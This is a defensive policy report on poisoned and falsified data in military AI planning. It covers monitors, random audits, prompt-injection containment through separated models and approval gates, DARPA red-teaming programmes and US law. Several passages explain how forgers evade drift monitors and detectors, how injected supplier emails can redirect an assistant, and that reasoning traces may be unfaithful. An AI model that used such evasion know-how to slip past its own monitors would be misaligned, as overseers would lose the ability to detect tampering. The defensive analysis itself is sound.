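Three images are too few to train a useful detector, so the method can't protect a small collection against heavy poisoning. Training a large language model 501 separate times would be impractical. A supply forecaster is a much better candidate because fitting a simple regression to 200 records takes almost no time, but some groups may contain very few days of heavy demand.

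When the models forecast a number instead of voting, the staff could use the median of their forecasts. Suppose that, without tampering, 11 models would forecast 370, 380, 385, 390, 395, 400, 405, 410, 415, 420 and 430 shells, giving a median of 400. Two false records can corrupt at most two of these forecasts, so the median would stay between the fourth and eighth honest ones, 390 and 410, however extreme the corrupted values are. A single corrupted forecast could move the average by any amount.

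*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) proves that any successful poisoning must leave a statistical trace, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power. The paper's test compares a dataset with an earlier, clean state of its source. On a collection of traffic-sign images, it missed 1.2 percent more poisoning than the best existing method but raised 0.4 percent fewer false alarms. On a standard set of small photographs, it was slightly better on both counts.

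The proof is weaker than the title suggests. It guarantees detection "with probability better than pure guessing", which a test with 51 percent accuracy would satisfy. It assumes that the source was clean at some point, but an army that buys a labelled collection may not know whether it was. It also assumes that the clean records are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Photographs of traffic signs may satisfy that condition, but consumption records surely don't, because the first week of an offensive differs from the quiet weeks before it.

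### Models that arrive already trained

An army that buys a finished model can't apply any of these training defences. The NSA guidance advises buyers to ask for a formal certification that the model is free of known compromised data, and for evidence that the developer's filters work. Such a certification wouldn't cover compromised data that hasn't been discovered. The guidance also calls filtering at web scale a "best-effort endeavor" and says that prescribing precise methods is impractical for now.

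A signature on the model file proves that the buyer received the file the developer released. Esfandiari and colleagues point out that this probably isn't enough, because developers sometimes train a new model on the answers of an existing one, and poison can pass from the old model to the new. Their own test wouldn't catch an attacker who altered the training code instead of the data. NIST calls building models that withstand such supply-chain attacks "a critical open problem".

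### Catching or limiting false records in use

According to the NSA guidance, slow change in a monitor's results is more likely to be drift, which happens when the world gradually departs from a model's training data, while abrupt change more likely means that somebody is trying to compromise the model. This rule of thumb could easily mislead a staff in wartime. Ammunition use jumps on the first day of an offensive without any tampering, and Naveiro's insider evaded the supermarket's monitor by making his changes gradually.

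A monitor can catch some gradual forgeries by comparing reports with a fixed baseline and adding up the differences:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + b − rₜ − k)

Here b is the baseline, rₜ the use reported on day t, and k a small allowance for ordinary variation. Suppose b is 100 shells, k is 2, and the alarm sounds when S passes 20. A forger reports 99 shells on the first day, 98 on the second, and so on. A monitor that compares each report only with the previous day's never finds a gap of more than one shell. But S reaches 21 on the eighth day, when the forger reports 92 shells.

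A forger who knows these settings can report 98 every day without setting off the alarm. The monitor then limits the lie to 2 percent, which is too little to redirect a convoy unless two units are very nearly tied. Somebody has to reset the baseline whenever real consumption changes. If the software resets it automatically from recent reports, the forger can move it. NIST describes the same weakness in detectors for industrial control systems, which operators often retrain on data from the running plant. An attacker who imitates faulty sensor signals during retraining can train the detector to ignore a later attack.

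Monitors that look for manipulated images have done badly against attackers who study them first. According to NIST, researchers bypassed ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs in one evaluation, and in another they defeated 13 defences by designing an attack for each. Both evaluations are several years old, but they show why a low success rate for familiar attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop a determined adversary.

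The 2025 taxonomy singles out three approaches that have held up better. Adversarial training trains the model on manipulated inputs labelled with the correct answers. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to an input many times and takes the most common answer, which guarantees that some answers will stay the same if the input changes by less than a certain amount. Formal verification can prove that no small change to the input will alter a small network's answer. NIST notes that all three trade some accuracy for robustness and need extra computation. They suit faint changes to an image, like those in the StarCraft study, but don't address a well-built decoy or a stock figure that someone has changed from 300 to 600.

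Independent sensors are a better defence against decoys, provided the program's rule for combining their readings guards against the error the staff most want to avoid. A second model can help in a similar way, and the NSA guidance recommends ensembles of distinct models because poisoned data may affect only some of them. If an attack fools each of two models 10 percent of the time and their failures are unrelated, it will fool both only 1 percent of the time. But attacks designed for one model often work on another, because the two may have learned similar boundaries between classes. Two forecasting models that use the same false stock report will both inherit its error. It would be more useful to base one model's shell forecast on the units' reports and the other's on the depot's deliveries.

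Software can also send uncertain cases to people. NIST describes a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages, built from several models, which passed uncertain cases to security analysts. Among 4,600 such pages, researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to evade detection, mostly by crude means such as cropping or blurring. The detector rightly flagged those 100 as uncertain, but researchers couldn't tell from this sample how many altered pages it had confidently accepted. About 98 percent of the flagged pages had not been altered in this way, so this defence adds to the alarm overload that staffs already face.

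Planning software can also contain errors by limiting how far a plan may change after one update. If a unit normally receives 50 pallets and the software may change that by at most ten without a person's approval, a false report can reduce the next delivery to 40 but not to zero. A forger who keeps sending false reports can still reduce deliveries to zero in five updates, so the software should also limit the total change over a week. These limits also slow honest corrections. A unit that suddenly needs 100 pallets would wait five updates unless someone approved an exception.

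### Which records could change the decision?

A staff can't verify every record, but it can use sensitivity analysis to find those that matter most. This means changing one figure at a time to see how far it can move before the recommendation changes. In the earlier target list, the rocket launcher scored 10.80 and the command post 7.56. Each score is a product of four numbers, so the launcher loses first place if any one of its numbers falls by more than 30 percent. An old time stamp would be enough to lower its urgency from 1.5 to just under 1.05, which would put the command post first. The truck park couldn't reach first place even if both its probabilities were raised to 1, because its score would still be only 4. Checking the launcher's time stamp is therefore a better use of an analyst's limited time than checking the truck park's label.

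For a supply plan with simple costs and limits, standard optimisation software can report how far each cost may move before a different plan becomes best. For other records, the software can raise and lower each figure by, say, 10 percent and solve the problem again each time. Testing 10,000 records this way means solving the problem 20,000 times, which may be quick for a small plan but slow for a large one.

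Testing one change at a time can miss combinations that alter the plan. In the example of the two nearly tied units, lowering A's recorded use by 5 percent and raising B's by 5 percent redirects the convoy, though neither change would alone. The analysis also can't flag a record that never arrived, like the email about the F-35 parts. Its list of decisive records would help a forger, so the staff should guard it at least as carefully as the plan.

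The choice of allocation rule can reduce the number of decisive records. If a depot divides a load S in proportion to each unit's shortfall hᵢ, and H is the sum of all the shortfalls, unit i receives

xᵢ = S × hᵢ / H

A small change in hᵢ produces a small change in xᵢ, so there is no threshold at which the whole load goes elsewhere. If ten units are each 40 pallets short and the depot has 200 to send, each gets 20. If a false report then halves one unit's shortfall, its share falls to about 10.5 and the other nine gain roughly one pallet each. That is still a serious loss for the unit, and a report that it needed nothing would cut its share to zero. The rule also can't divide a single bridge or radar, and it sends out more half-empty trucks.

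### Restricting what a language model can do

Signatures and format checks do not stop a prompt injection in a genuine supplier's email, because the email did come from the supplier's account. Training a model to ignore such text reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

A stricter design divides the work between two models. One receives only the officer's request and selects which tools to use. The other processes the suppliers' messages but has no tools, and can return only values for fixed fields, such as an item code, a quantity and a date. Ordinary software passes these values on, so an instruction hidden in a message cannot reach the model that controls the tools.

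The hidden instruction can still make the reading model return the wrong date, and the planner will use that date as it would any other false record. The separation also weakens if the software lets free text through, because a summary can carry an instruction. Officers lose some flexibility, since an assistant built this way can't carry out whatever steps an attached order describes, and some officers will want it to.

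Minimum permissions reduce the damage when separation fails. An assistant that summarises 40 supplier messages needs permission only to read those messages. If it has no permission to edit delivery dates, it can't change one even when it follows an injected instruction to do so. Administrators could also withdraw an assistant's permission to change records for the rest of a session once it has read outside text. These limits are inconvenient because somebody has to enter the changes by hand. They also don't prevent a planted passage from causing the assistant to leave a warning out of its summary, which could still happen.

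For tasks that do need a tool, the software can hold each consequential request, such as an ammunition order, until a person approves it. The software that carries out the request must enforce this hold, because a model may not follow a written policy on when to seek approval. In the OpenAI tests of office work, such a policy more than halved GPT-5.6 Sol's unintended outcomes but made little difference to Astra's. Those tests involved no attacker.

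An approval gate also fails if the approver sees only the assistant's description of the request. The approval screen should show the old and new values directly from the database, so that the approver can see if an order is for the wrong brigade even when the assistant calls it routine.

The most relevant recent result against an adaptive attacker is the coding test of Claude Opus 4.8 that VentureBeat reported. The safeguards blocked about 70 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, but still let through roughly one attempt in 48. Safeguards with that record would be useful for an assistant that can only draft text, but would not justify letting one place ammunition orders without approval.

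### From GARD to SABER

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has run two programmes on these problems. The first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), looked for defences that would work against broad categories of attack. Budget documents quoted in DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) called existing defences "brittle", because their developers had focused on individual attacks and had tested the defences weakly.

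DARPA's *GARD* page lists resources that the researchers produced for public use, including a virtual testbed called Armory, a toolbox for attacking and defending models, and a dataset for studying physical patches that confuse object detectors. Armory lets researchers repeat and alter tests of a defence against "known attacks and relevant scenarios" (DARPA, 2021). That makes results easier to compare, but a defence can withstand every known attack and still fail against one designed specifically for it.

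By March 2024, DARPA had passed some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's AI office. Matt Turek, a DARPA official, called the defences state of the art, though the DefenseScoop article gives no success rates. The Pentagon had requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 but requested nothing for 2025 because the programme was ending.

DARPA's next programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is building a red team, a group that plays the adversary, to attack military systems in realistic conditions. Researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, with full control of the data and access to the model. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) cautions that these findings may not carry over to operations. According to DARPA's *SABER* page, the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown".

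The plan has four stages over about two years, according to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. After four months of preparation, the red team spends nine months on four exercises against unmanned ground vehicles, then repeats the work with drones. The final stage is for recording the lessons. Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, told the magazine that earlier work had focused too much on the model, even though an enemy could also attack the sensors, the data pipeline or the communication links.

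Two details of the design address weaknesses in older tests. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team will receive different amounts of information about the systems, to measure how much an attacker's access matters, and it must consider several sensors at once. The ground vehicle has colour cameras and a laser scanner, and the drone has colour and thermal cameras, so a patch that fools only one camera may achieve very little.

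DARPA's SABER programme seems to be at an early stage. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for BAE in February 2026. In May, 14 months after DARPA announced the programme, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million award to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. DARPA doesn't appear to have published any results.

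When results come, they will concern vehicles that drive or fly themselves. Bastian mentions resupply as a possible job for them, so the exercises may show whether an enemy can stop or divert an unmanned truck. DARPA would need to add a planner to the systems under test for the exercises to show whether a false stock report could send the truck to the wrong brigade.

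## What can staffs and procurement offices do when data may be false?

Before a planning staff does something it can't undo, it can check the relevant record against an independent source. In the two-unit example, where someone recorded unit A's daily use as 90 pallets instead of 100, a call to A's supply sergeant would have exposed the false figure before the convoy left. The caller should take the sergeant's phone number from the staff's own directory, because whoever forged the report could also have changed the phone number on it.

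A second source is independent if it would still be right when the first one is forged. For example, a driver who has just left the depot is independent of the depot's database, but a dashboard that reads the database isn't, and neither is a second chatbot that searches the same web pages as the first.

For some facts, a staff has nobody to call for confirmation. Hershkovitz observes that models for tracking satellites have no ground truth to check against, so their mistakes are hard to correct. In such cases, the staff can at least tell the commander that nobody has confirmed the satellite's position.

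### What random checks can find

A physical count checks the records against the actual stock, so it can expose a forgery that leaves the books balanced. Someone other than the bookkeeper should do the count without seeing the recorded figure, since a soldier who expects 450 shells may stop counting at 450. Stock also moves during the day. If the records show 550 shells at 06:00 and a count at 10:00 finds 430, the counter should check with the units whether they drew the other 120 in between.

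No staff can check everything. If a share f of the records is false and the staff check n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| Share of records that are false | Records checked | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 63% |
| 1% | 300 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 300 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 95% |

A staff that checks 300 records from a database and finds nothing wrong can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 percent of the database's records are false. If the database holds 100,000 records, nearly 1,000 could still be false.

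The formula assumes that checkers recognise every false record they look at. If they recognise only 60 percent, the chance in the table's first row falls from 63 to 45 percent.

Random checks rarely catch a single forgery. If one record in 10,000 is false, 300 checks will find it 3 percent of the time. They work better against someone who has to keep lying. The insider who fooled the simulated supermarket's monitor falsified three weeks of sales. If an auditor had checked his latest figure against the till receipts with a probability of 3 percent each day, the chance of catching him within the three weeks would have been 47 percent. Lowering the figures gradually wouldn't have protected him, because they still wouldn't have matched the receipts.

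Most errors in the sample will be honest mistakes, but the sample still measures how common errors are. If a depot's error rate is normally 2 percent, a sample of 300 should contain about 6 errors. A sample with 18 would be very unlikely by chance, and somebody should find out what changed, whether the cause is an intruder or a new clerk.

### Checking the records that decide something

One false entry can redirect a convoy, so staffs should spend most of their checks on the figures that would change the plan if they were wrong. Sensitivity analysis can list these figures. Suppose the list for tomorrow's convoys has 40 records and the staff have time to check 20. If they always check the top 20, a forger who learns this will falsify the 21st undetected. If they instead pick 20 at random each day, every record has a 50% chance of being checked, and a forger who needs to falsify one record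 on each of three days has only a one-in-eight chance of escaping detection all three times.

Perhaps a tenth of all checks should still go to records that don't seem to matter. Several small forgeries can together change a plan even if no single one would, and a record that doesn't affect tomorrow's convoy may still enter the forecasting model's next training set.

### Sources, dates and AI labels

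Staff can check a recommendation much faster if the screen shows where its main facts came from, when someone observed them, and how many original sources support them. Designers should limit the number of these labels, because officers will stop reading a screen with a dozen warnings on every line.

AI-written reports need a label too, as the case of the Chinese ship showed. But a plain "AI-generated" mark may soon mean little, since so many people in the Pentagon now use chatbots that a large share of reports could carry it. A more useful label would state what the software did, such as whether it corrected an analyst's grammar or decided what a cargo manifest meant. The label also has to stay with the conclusion when someone copies that conclusion into a slide, since labels tend to get lost there.

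In a memo published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways want software to keep logs and human-readable reasoning traces. A trace is the text in which a language model works through a problem before it answers. A reviewer could use it to find where the model left a warning out of a summary. However, a model can produce a flawless trace from a false stock figure, and a trace may not reflect what actually led to the answer, which is presumably why they ask for "faithful" ones. A log of the documents the model retrieved is probably more useful for detecting tampering.

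### Exercises with corrupted data

Hershkovitz recommends wargames that test how analysts and decision-makers behave when AI outputs are plausible but unreliable. He wants these exercises to stress institutions as well as models. CSET's *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* similarly advises that senior decision-makers take part in testing the systems they will rely on. Their participation matters because a commander decides whether to delay a strike for a phone call, and junior analysts in a classroom can't show what that commander would do.

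In such an exercise, umpires could copy a day's planning data, alter a few records and keep a list of the changes. The staff would then plan as usual. The umpires would note which false records the staff found, how long it took, whether the final plan was still wrong, and how many honest records the staff rejected. Some runs should contain no false records, and the staff shouldn't know which, so that they can't get a perfect score by distrusting everything.

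One exercise can't establish much about a unit. A staff that catches 8 of 10 planted records could plausibly have a true detection rate from 44 to 97 percent. The umpires have to keep the altered copy away from live systems, or the exercise could corrupt the next round of training.

There is little evidence that any of these measures work against deliberate falsification. The Air Force's planning trials and DARPA's current red-teaming programme appear to have produced none so far. Hershkovitz writes that how organisations respond to suspected poisoning still needs research. The ship case is some evidence for going back to the sources, but one success against an ordinary error doesn't show how often such reviews fail.

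### Working without the planner

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that capable software will tempt leaders to assign fewer people and less time to decisions, which could leave an army less resilient when the software fails. For example, a team of 20 that uses software to do the work of 2,000 can't do all of that work by hand.

The manual fallback therefore has to be a simpler plan. In the two-unit example, an officer who distrusts every consumption figure could send 50 pallets to each unit. Unit A would last 3.5 days and unit B 3.8, the same to one decimal place as if the load were divided by shortfall. An equal split works well here only because the two units have nearly equal needs. It would work badly for a unit with half a day's ammunition left, so units need a way to report an emergency by voice.

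Staff also have to practise their fallback procedures. Rosen and Anderson-Samways worry that people who repeatedly defer to AI recommendations may lose the ability to make complex assessments themselves. If they are right, a fallback that has been written down but never practised will fail when staff first need it.

It helps to decide beforehand when to switch to manual checks. Hershkovitz argues that commanders who can't tell whether a recommendation reflects reality or manipulation will slow down, which hands the initiative to the adversary. An agreed trigger would limit argument about whether to trust the system. For instance, after two confirmed forgeries in one day, staff might have to confirm every convoy by phone until someone finds the cause. The trigger should stay secret, or an adversary could set it off on purpose.

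### Restoring a trusted copy

To recover from tampering, a depot needs backups of its records that everyday accounts can't alter, and it needs to know when the tampering began. If a forger started three weeks ago and the depot keeps only two weeks of backups, every backup contains false entries.

Restoring an older copy removes the legitimate entries made since, so staff have to re-enter them from papers or systems that the intruder couldn't reach. For stock levels, a new count may well be quicker. The false records may also have affected the forecasting model's parameters and the assistant's saved notes, so staff need to restore earlier versions of those too.

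A procurement office has to plan for false data before it signs the contract. It can require the vendor to keep dated versions of the model, along with the data behind each one, and ask for a function that reruns a plan with one source left out. If leaving out a single supplier's records changes where the plan sends a convoy, the staff know which supplier to contact.

### What three policy papers recommend

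CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* makes five recommendations. Commanders should set when, where and in what context staff may use a decision support system. Operators should train on its limitations and, for lethal operations, pass examinations. Units should go through regular certification. Each unit should have a responsible AI officer, modelled on existing safety posts, and that officer should record flaws and mistakes.

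Of these measures, collecting error reports in one office would probably help most against tampering. If ten units each find one odd delivery date, each will correct it as a typing error. An office that sees all ten reports might notice that the dates came from the same carrier's account.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways go further on targeting. They want a named person in the chain of command to be accountable for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets. They also want operators to review every such target carefully at each stage of the targeting cycle. In addition, they call for mandatory legal reviews, purchasing standards for resistance to manipulation, and stress tests with time pressure in simulated "military ranges".

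Reviewing every target at every stage would take a lot of work. At the pace of Operation Epic Fury, three 20-minute reviews of each target would occupy 43 analysts, compared with 14 for a single review. Naming an accountable person might make that person more careful, but it would be unfair to someone without the time or means to check the sources.

Hershkovitz is more pessimistic and assumes that some poisoning will get through whatever anyone does. He advises agencies to demand provenance and integrity controls when developers create datasets and models, and to have procedures for working under uncertainty. All three papers rely more on argument than on tests of the measures they propose.

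### What American law requires

The main American rules are in the defence authorisation act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a department-wide policy on AI security. The policy must address model tampering, prompt injection and supply chain attacks, and set standards for auditing and monitoring systems against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". A report on existing practice was due by 31 August 2026. The section doesn't require the Pentagon to publish the policy or the report.

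*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) orders a security framework for contractors that covers data poisoning, tampering, insider threats and incident reporting, and then requires the Pentagon to write it into its contracting rules. The law sets a deadline for a progress update but none for the framework. Its definition of covered technology includes the data used to develop a system but doesn't mention the daily stock reports and sensor feeds that a finished system reads. The duty to address tampering might cover them. A supplier could conceivably meet the rules on training data and still deliver a planner that accepts any plausible stock figure.

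*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) requires a Pentagon team to finish a standard method for assessing AI models by June 2027, and the department to apply it to all major AI systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year and meets other conditions on its purpose and the harm a compromise would cause. Maven has far more than 500 users, but a specialised targeting tool with 20 would be excluded, however much harm a false record in it could do. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) also criticise this exclusion in *The NDAA*, and add that the timetable is slow for a field in which developers release new models many times a year.

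The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, normally requires senior officials to approve such a weapon before development and again before use, according to Basumallik and colleagues. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the directive doesn't cover software that recommends targets to people, and they want the Pentagon to amend it.

| Measure | Who recommends it | Closest provision in US law |
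|---|---|---|
| Review of every AI-generated target | Rosen and Anderson-Samways | None in Sections 1512, 1513 or 1533 |
| Training and examinations for operators | CSET | Security training under Section 1512, but no examination |
| Exercises with unreliable outputs | Hershkovitz | Testing procedures under Section 1533, due in June 2027 |
| Records of incidents | CSET | Incident reporting in the Section 1513 framework |
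| Early provenance and integrity controls | Hershkovitz | Supply chain and poisoning risks in the Section 1513 framework |

Congress may add a programme to report, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department. The House included one in its version of the next defence act, which it passed on 22 July 2026, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Senate had not yet begun floor debate on its own version. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that the proposal includes protected disclosures but leaves other details vague. Protection matters because a clerk who expects punishment for a wrong stock figure will quietly correct it instead of reporting it.

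MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027* reported that the House draft also contained a framework for deploying AI models faster and a pilot of near-real-time cyber monitoring in logistics and command systems.

### Does checking defeat the purpose?

These checks could slow down AI planners, which armies buy for their speed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy memo of January 2026 contains the line "speed wins". Section 1513 requires the department to weigh security against delay, and Basumallik and colleagues suspect that it will favour speed. A more hopeful account in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, describes AI security as an area where the Pentagon and Congress appear to agree.

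Speed and careful checking conflict less in deliberate planning than it might seem. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco estimate that software could cut the time needed to match aircraft to targets from 12–18 hours to perhaps a few, including review. If "a few" means three, a staff could spend another three hours checking sources and still finish 6 to 12 hours sooner. In their study of ammunition resupply, they note that planners can use the time saved either to react faster or to examine the plan more closely.

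A launcher that will drive away in ten minutes is a harder case, because a 20-minute check amounts to letting it go. The amount of checking should therefore depend on what a mistake would cost and whether anyone could reverse it. Roughly, a check is worth making if

p × r × L > c

where p is the chance that the record is false, r the chance that the check would reveal it, L the loss this would prevent, and c the cost of the delay. Suppose that 1 percent of records are false, a phone call exposes nine in ten of them, and a misdirected convoy costs a unit a full day, or 1,440 minutes. The call then saves 13 minutes on average, so it is worth making if it takes ten. If only 0.1 percent of records are false, it saves little more than a minute. And if the trucks can turn round after an hour, L is much smaller, and the staff could let the convoy leave and make the call while it is on the road.

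A missile strike can't be undone, and the deaths of people in a misidentified school can't be measured in minutes. Waiting can also kill people if the launcher is real and fires again. The formula doesn't show how to weigh those deaths against each other, which is a reason for commanders to set the rules before a crisis rather than leave them to whoever is on shift.

Reviewing some targets less strictly than others also gives an adversary something to exploit. If urgent targets get a lighter review, a forger will try to make a false target look urgent, perhaps by planting a report that it is about to move. The strictness of the review should therefore depend mainly on the harm the weapon would do if the data were wrong, which the staff can judge from the weapon and the map.
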